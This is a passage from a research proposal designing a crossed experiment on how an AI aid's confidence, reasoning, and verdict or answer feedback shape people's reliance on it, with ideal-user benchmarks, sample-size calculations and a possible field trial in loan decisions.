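| Outcome feedback and ground truth | Xiong and colleagues | No: everyone got a verdict, and there was no aid |

Experiments on confidence and verdicts have each tested only some of the combinations. *As Confidence Aligns* always showed confidence and varied the verdicts, while Behzad and colleagues always gave verdicts and varied the confidence. Both experiments therefore lacked a group that received neither.

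Education research has compared verdicts ("right" or "wrong") with correct answers, though the learners had no aid to advise them. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of how testing helps people learn, concludes that verdicts alone do little or nothing for learning, whereas the correct answer helps. In most studies, explaining why that answer is correct adds no benefit. These findings do not show which of the two kinds of feedback, verdicts or correct answers, better teaches people how far to rely on an adviser.

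Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web turned up no experiment that crosses three or four of the kinds of feedback. A few studies resemble one but fall short. Warren and colleagues had a three-way design, but only the explanations were ever absent. *Engaging with AI* tested six displays on separate groups of 18 people and never combined the displays, and Papantonis and Belle added their displays in a fixed order. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) crossed explanations with a tutorial, but the tutorial gave people both verdicts and reasons why the correct answer was better than the one they had chosen, so its effect could come from either.

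### The task and the sixteen conditions

The task needs at least three possible answers, so that learning that one is wrong does not reveal the right one. A fourth leaves more doubt about which is right. For example, participants could read six gauges on an imaginary pump and decide which of four faults it has. Because the pump is invented, no participant has expertise with it, and the researchers know the correct answer. The aid recommends a fault. If the condition includes process information, the screen also lists the readings the aid used and the fault each one pointed to. In some of the cases where the aid is wrong, the list omits a reading that the participant can see on the gauges.

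Each of the four kinds of feedback is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, from advice alone to advice with all four kinds. Researchers assign people to conditions at random. Each person stays in one condition, because what they learn from a verdict would carry over to the next.

The 16 conditions provide only 12 distinct sets of information, because someone who sees the correct answer and remembers their own can work out the verdict. Being told "you were wrong" adds nothing to "the answer was B". The four duplicate conditions are still useful. If adding an explicit verdict to the correct answer changes behaviour, it must do so by drawing attention to the result, since it tells people nothing new.

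### Varying the aid

Half the participants in each condition should get an aid that is more accurate than they are, and half a less accurate one. If everyone got the more accurate aid, feedback that only made people follow it more often would look like an improvement. If pilot tests set the difficulty so that people working alone are right about 60% of the time, the two aids could be right 75% and 45% of the time. A combination that only increases reliance will then raise accuracy with the better aid and lower it with the worse one, while a combination that helps people tell good advice from bad should raise accuracy with both.

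Among people who see confidence, half should see calibrated figures and half inflated ones. Suppose the better aid is right 95% of the time on six cases in ten and 45% of the time on the other four. The calibrated version would display 95% and 45%, and the inflated version 99% and 70%. Both separate the cases equally well, so someone who has learned what the figures mean can do equally well with either. But someone who is right 60% of the time and believes the inflated figures will follow the aid even on the cases where it is right only 45% of the time, because it displays 70%. Verdicts and correct answers give people a chance to discover that the figures are inflated.

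Calibration can vary only in conditions where participants see confidence. The eight conditions that show confidence therefore have four groups each, and the eight without it have two each, for a total of 48 groups.

### The order of events

| Block | Cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20 | People answer without the aid and without feedback |
| Learning | 60 | First answer; advice, with confidence or reasoning if the condition includes them; final answer; then the verdict or correct answer, if included |
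| No verdicts or answers | 20 | The same advice screens as before, with nothing afterwards |
| Bare advice | 20 | Everyone sees only the aid's recommendation |

The third block tests whether people have learned to use the confidence or reasoning that the aid shows them. The fourth block shows everyone the same screen and tests what they now believe about the aid itself. People always answer before seeing the advice, so their first answers also show whether they have become better at reading gauges.

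*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) provides a precedent for removing feedback at the end. Participants got immediate right-or-wrong feedback in training but none in the main phase, because the researchers wanted to keep them from changing their judgements of the AI's ability while reliance was being measured.

Participants can easily get feedback in conditions that are supposed to lack it. In the experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, all the students got verdicts during training, even those who got none later. Information about earnings can also act as feedback. During a break in the first phase of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, participants learned what their chance of winning a $4 bonus would have been on their performance so far, which in effect summarized their outcomes. The researchers withheld this in the final phase. In the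 pump experiment, nobody should learn their earnings until the end.

People without feedback should also spend as long looking at each case as everyone else. *Knowing About Knowing* handled a similar problem by giving people who had no tutorial the four tutorial tasks as ordinary cases.

People may grow attached to a first answer, so a small extra group should see the advice from the start. Comparing this group with the others would show how much answering before seeing the advice affects the results.

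The main measures are final accuracy, and sensitivity and bias when the first answer and the advice conflict. Trust and decision time need to be measured separately because one can change without the other. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the more detailed display cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds but had no detectable effect on trust, which depended on the aid's reliability.

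### How much an ideal user could gain

If showing the aid's confidence helped more than showing its reasoning, this might be because people find confidence easier to use, or because the confidence figures revealed more of the aid's mistakes. Researchers could not tell which without measuring how informative each display is.

*Engaging with AI* scored its displays for information load, from 0.6 for confidence levels to nearly 2 for questions generated by the AI. This index measures how much information users have to take in, but not how much it could improve their decisions. A better measure, from decision theory, is the best score that an ideal user could reach with the display. An ideal user knows how often each thing on the screen goes with a correct answer and always picks the option most likely to be correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring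 AI Reliance*, use this score as the upper limit for a person working with an aid. Their lower limit is the better of the scores from always following the aid and never following it.

A display's score depends heavily on what the ideal user already knows. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation has no value to an ideal user who has all the data on the case and the aid's prediction. The explanation is computed from those two things, so it adds no information. By that standard, every process display would score zero. The ideal user for the pump experiment should therefore know only the person's first answer, the aid's answer and whatever the display adds.

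Take the better aid, right 75% of the time, and a person who is right 60% of the time, with unrelated errors. With bare advice, the ideal user always follows the aid and scores 75%. With calibrated confidence, the ideal user follows the 95% advice and falls back on the person's own answer otherwise:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

Now suppose the reasoning display has a visible omission in 60% of the cases where the aid is wrong and a harmless one in 10% of the cases where it is right. An omission then appears in 22.5% of all cases, and the aid is right in only a third of those. The ideal user keeps the person's answer when there is an omission and follows the aid otherwise, which also gives 81%.

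| Added to the advice | Best possible score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | |
| Confidence | 81.0% | 6.0 points |
| Reasoning, omissions visible in 60% of wrong advice | 81.0% | 6.0 points |
| Reasoning, omissions visible in 30% of wrong advice | 76.5% | 1.5 points |
| Confidence and the 60% reasoning display | 82.2% | 7.2 points |

The comparison between confidence and reasoning is fair with the 60% display, but with the 30% display, confidence would probably do better, and researchers would learn little about how people use either.

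The last row assumes that the two warnings are independent once one knows whether the advice is right. Even then, using both displays gains only 7.2 points, compared with 12 if their separate gains simply added, so an ideal user would show an interaction of −4.8 points. This happens because both displays expose many of the same mistakes, and because following the aid is still the better choice when only one display gives a warning. An observed interaction should therefore be compared with the ideal user's interaction rather than with zero, since people who showed the same overlap would be using the displays well.

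Two displays that help one person equally may help another person unequally. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, the confidence display would be worth 10 points and the 60% reasoning display about 8. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of an aid's signal should be judged together with the person's own information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures a signal by what it adds to the information already in people's decisions. Researchers can calculate the benchmark separately for each participant from the accuracy of that person's first answers.

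Written explanations are harder to score because almost every one is unique. A careless calculation would match each text to its own correct answer, so the ideal user would appear never to be wrong. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar displays and testing the result on cases they had set aside. They tried this method on four kinds of explanation for a single model that reads chest X-rays. Explanations that showed a similar patient carried more information by themselves than explanations that scored each feature's contribution.

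Verdicts and correct answers need a different benchmark because they arrive too late to help with the case they concern. An ideal user can only learn from them for later cases. Suppose the user does not know which of the two aids they have. Following the aid would be right 60% of the time on average, and so would ignoring it. A user who knew which aid they had would be right 67.5% of the time on average, so identifying the aid can raise accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points. After seeing 20 correct answers, an ideal learner would identify the aid about 92% of the time.

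People learn about the aid more slowly when feedback only tells them whether their final answer was right, because if they override the aid and are wrong, they can't be sure whether the aid was right. With the better aid, this would happen in 37% of cases to someone who always kept their own answer. Even people with no feedback have some evidence of the aid's accuracy, because they would agree with the better aid in 48% of cases and with the worse one in 34%. Simulating an ideal learner in each condition would take all this into account.

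Guo, Wu and colleagues also use the benchmark to divide a person's shortfall into two losses, one from following the aid too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. In the pump task with calibrated confidence, the ideal user follows the aid in 49% of disagreements. Someone who tossed a coin in every disagreement would follow it about as often but score only 67.5%, compared with the ideal user's 81%. Almost all of that loss comes from following the aid in the wrong cases, so urging this person to trust the aid more, or to trust it less, would not address the problem.

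Guo and Wu's method divides these losses by the gap between the upper and lower limits. That fails for the bare-advice condition here, where both limits are 75% and the gap is zero, so it is safer to report the losses in percentage points.

### How many people

Suppose each person contributes one score, such as their accuracy in the last two blocks, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of σ. With N people in total, a main effect compares the half who had one kind of feedback with the half who did not. Its standard error is

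√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages, each from a quarter of the people:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

With a two-sided 5% test, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that line, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. If d is the true effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed is

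main effect: N = (2.8 × 2/d)²

two-way interaction: N = (2.8 × 4/d)²

A three-way interaction, which is how much a two-way interaction depends on a third factor, doubles the standard error again.

| | Effect of 0.3 standard deviations | Effect of 0.15 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | about 350 people | about 1,400 |
| Two-way interaction | about 1,400 | about 5,600 |
| Three-way interaction | about 5,600 | about 22,300 |

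These are totals for the whole experiment. Crossing the four kinds of feedback is efficient because every comparison uses data from every participant, so the same 350 people, or about 22 per condition, are enough to estimate all four main effects.

Estimating an interaction takes a much larger sample than estimating a main effect. The figure in the statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) combines a fourfold increase because the standard error is twice as large with another fourfold increase from assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Under that assumption, an experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and significant estimates of the interaction are on average more than three times too large.

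The second assumption can be wrong. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a later post on the same argument, gives examples with a main effect of 20. If the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect. If the effects are 10 and 30, it takes 4 times as many, and if they are 0 and 40, it takes the same number. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 shapes of interaction for this reason, according to whether the second factor weakens, removes or reverses the effect of the first. In the ideal-user example, confidence has a main effect of 3.6 points and an interaction with reasoning of −4.8. Overlap that strong would take only 2.25 times as many people to detect as the main effect, but reinforcement, if it exists, may well be subtler.

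How researchers analyze the data affects how many people they need. If they code each kind of feedback as 0 or 1 in a regression with all the interactions, the coefficient for confidence compares only two of the 16 conditions, confidence alone and bare advice. Estimating that difference takes eight times as many people as estimating the main effect, which they get by coding absence as −½ and presence as +½. With six two-way interactions to test, at least one false positive is fairly likely. Dividing the 5% significance level among the six tests reduces that risk, but it raises the required sample from 1,400 people to about 2,150 for an interaction of 0.3, and from 5,600 to about 8,600 for one of 0.15.

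### Repeated trials and fractional designs

Giving each person more cases can reduce the number of people. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, each single answer has a standard deviation of s, and each person judges n cases, their scores have a standard deviation of

√(τ² + s²/n)

The car-pricing experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how much it would help to have each person judge more cases. Its 240 participants judged 16 cars each, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.5 points. Chance alone would produce about 12 points with so few cases, and the researchers found almost no stable differences between people in their model. With a two-sided test, the experiment could reliably detect a main effect of about 4.2 points and an interaction of about 8.3. (The researchers' figure of 3.7 points for a main effect matches a one-sided test.) The observed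 interaction was 1.7 points, which would take about 5,700 people to detect. If each person judged 64 cars instead of 16, the standard deviation would halve and about 1,400 people would be enough.

Adding more cases per person stops helping once stable differences between people dominate. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of their scores won't fall below 5, however many cases each person judges. People also tire, and in a learning experiment their answers to later cases are affected by what they learned from earlier ones. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, 100 people judging 60 cases each provide less information than 6,000 people judging one case each. Mishra's cars differed greatly in difficulty, so an experiment that used only a handful of cases might find an effect specific to those cases.

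A fractional design runs only some of the conditions. The standard half of this design would keep the eight conditions with an even number of kinds of feedback: bare advice, the six pairs, and all four kinds together. It cannot answer the question, however, because it mixes each two-way interaction with another. For instance, it cannot separate the interaction between confidence and process information from the one between verdicts and correct answers. The second is almost certainly negative, since a correct answer already contains the verdict, so it could hide real reinforcement between confidence and process information. Halving the conditions also would not reduce the number of people needed, because precision depends on the total number across all conditions.

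A better way to reduce the number of conditions is to drop the four duplicates. After each case, people would get nothing, a verdict or the correct answer, each with or without confidence information and with or without process information, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. The experiment would lose only the test of whether an explicit verdict draws attention to what people could already work out.

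### Telling the patterns apart

To show that two effects simply add, researchers need positive evidence that the interaction is negligible. An equivalence test supplies it. Before collecting data, the researchers name the smallest interaction that would matter, say 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. They may claim that there is no meaningful interaction only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15. If the true interaction is zero, the number of people needed for 80% power is

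N = ((1.645 + 1.28) × 4/0.15)²

or about 6,100. The 1.645 sets the width of the interval, and the 1.28 allows for a 10% chance of straying past the margin on each side.

The interaction in Mishra's experiment fails such a test. It was 1.08 on the odds scale, where 1 means no interaction, with a 90% interval from about 0.85 to 1.38. The interval includes 1, so the experiment did not find an interaction. It did not rule out a useful one either, because the upper end would be worth roughly 7 points of accuracy, more than either display achieved alone.

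Suppose one kind of feedback raises accuracy by 4 points on its own and another by 3. The four possible patterns would look like this.

| Pattern | Gain from both | Interaction | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 7 points | 0 | The 90% interval for the interaction lies inside the margin |
| Overlapping | 5 points | −2 | The interaction is clearly negative, and both together are at least as good as the better kind alone |
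| Reinforcing | 10 points | +3 | The interaction is clearly positive |
| Interfering | 2 points | −5 | Both together are clearly worse than the better kind alone |

A negative interaction can reflect either overlap, which wastes effort, or interference, which does harm, so it is not enough to tell a designer which kind of feedback to remove. Comparing both kinds together with the better one alone distinguishes overlap from interference, and it requires only about half as many people as testing the interaction. An interval that includes zero but extends past the margin supports none of the four conclusions.

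To check for overlap, the researchers should next subtract the ideal user's interaction from the one people show. If both are −4.8 points, the displays duplicate each other. If people show −8 and the ideal user still shows −4.8, people are also failing to use information that the second display adds, perhaps because the screen is too crowded. The researchers should repeat the comparison separately for the better and the worse aid, and for sensitivity as well as accuracy.

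An experiment with 384 people in each of the 16 conditions, or 6,144 in all, would have 80% power to detect two-way interactions of 0.15 and three-way interactions of 0.3, before any correction for multiple tests. The sample would also be just large enough for the equivalence test, and about three times the size of the largest experiment by Yin and colleagues. At the £8.82 an hour that Mishra and colleagues paid, 45-minute sessions would cost about £41,000 before fees and bonuses, which a few laboratories could afford together.

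### When the truth comes late or never

One objection to this experiment is that few jobs resemble the pump task. Doctors and loan officers don't learn the correct answer ten seconds after each decision. Study participants also usually differ from the people who do such jobs, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

Some decisions also prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. In an example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a physician decides against a biopsy, and nobody finds out whether the patient had the disease. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

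The objection applies most to the conditions with verdicts and correct answers, whose benefits may shrink or vanish when feedback is slow. It applies less to the four conditions with neither, which resemble work where people never learn the correct answer, and how people behave in such work matters in its own right. Lu and Yin report three randomised experiments on this situation in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. People's reliance depended significantly on how often the model agreed with them when they felt highly confident, much as Pescetelli and Yeung proposed for people without verdicts.

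The laboratory version could also test delayed feedback by adding two groups. Both would get their verdicts in a batch after every 20 cases, but only one would see the advice and confidence for each case beside the verdict. If only that group learned, the problem with late feedback would be mostly that people forget those details, and a well-designed report could fix it.

Lending would suit a field version of this experiment. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an ASU News interview about research on loan decisions, the researcher says that performance improves when institutions carefully design how staff and algorithms interact, which includes making the model's reasoning visible where appropriate. A lender could randomly assign branches to show officers the aid's confidence, its reasoning, both or neither. Half the branches in each group would also get a monthly report showing how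 each approved loan was doing and what advice officers had seen when they approved it.

Ground truth is harder to provide. The lender could mix old applications with known repayment records into the officers' normal work and, right after each decision, show whether the loan was repaid. Those records cover only people the lender approved, so it would also need to approve a small random share of applicants just below its usual threshold and accept the losses. Without these extra approvals, officers and researchers would learn only about the mistakes that come from lending too freely.

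Assigning whole branches prevents colleagues from sharing what their screens show, but it costs precision. With m officers per branch and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the sample must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten officers per branch and a within-branch correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. Detecting a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations would then take about 510 officers, and detecting a two-way interaction of the same size would take about 2,000. Few lenders could test even one interaction, let alone sixteen conditions. A more practical approach is to identify the one or two most useful combinations in the laboratory, then test them in branches against the best single kind of feedback for long enough that some loans default.
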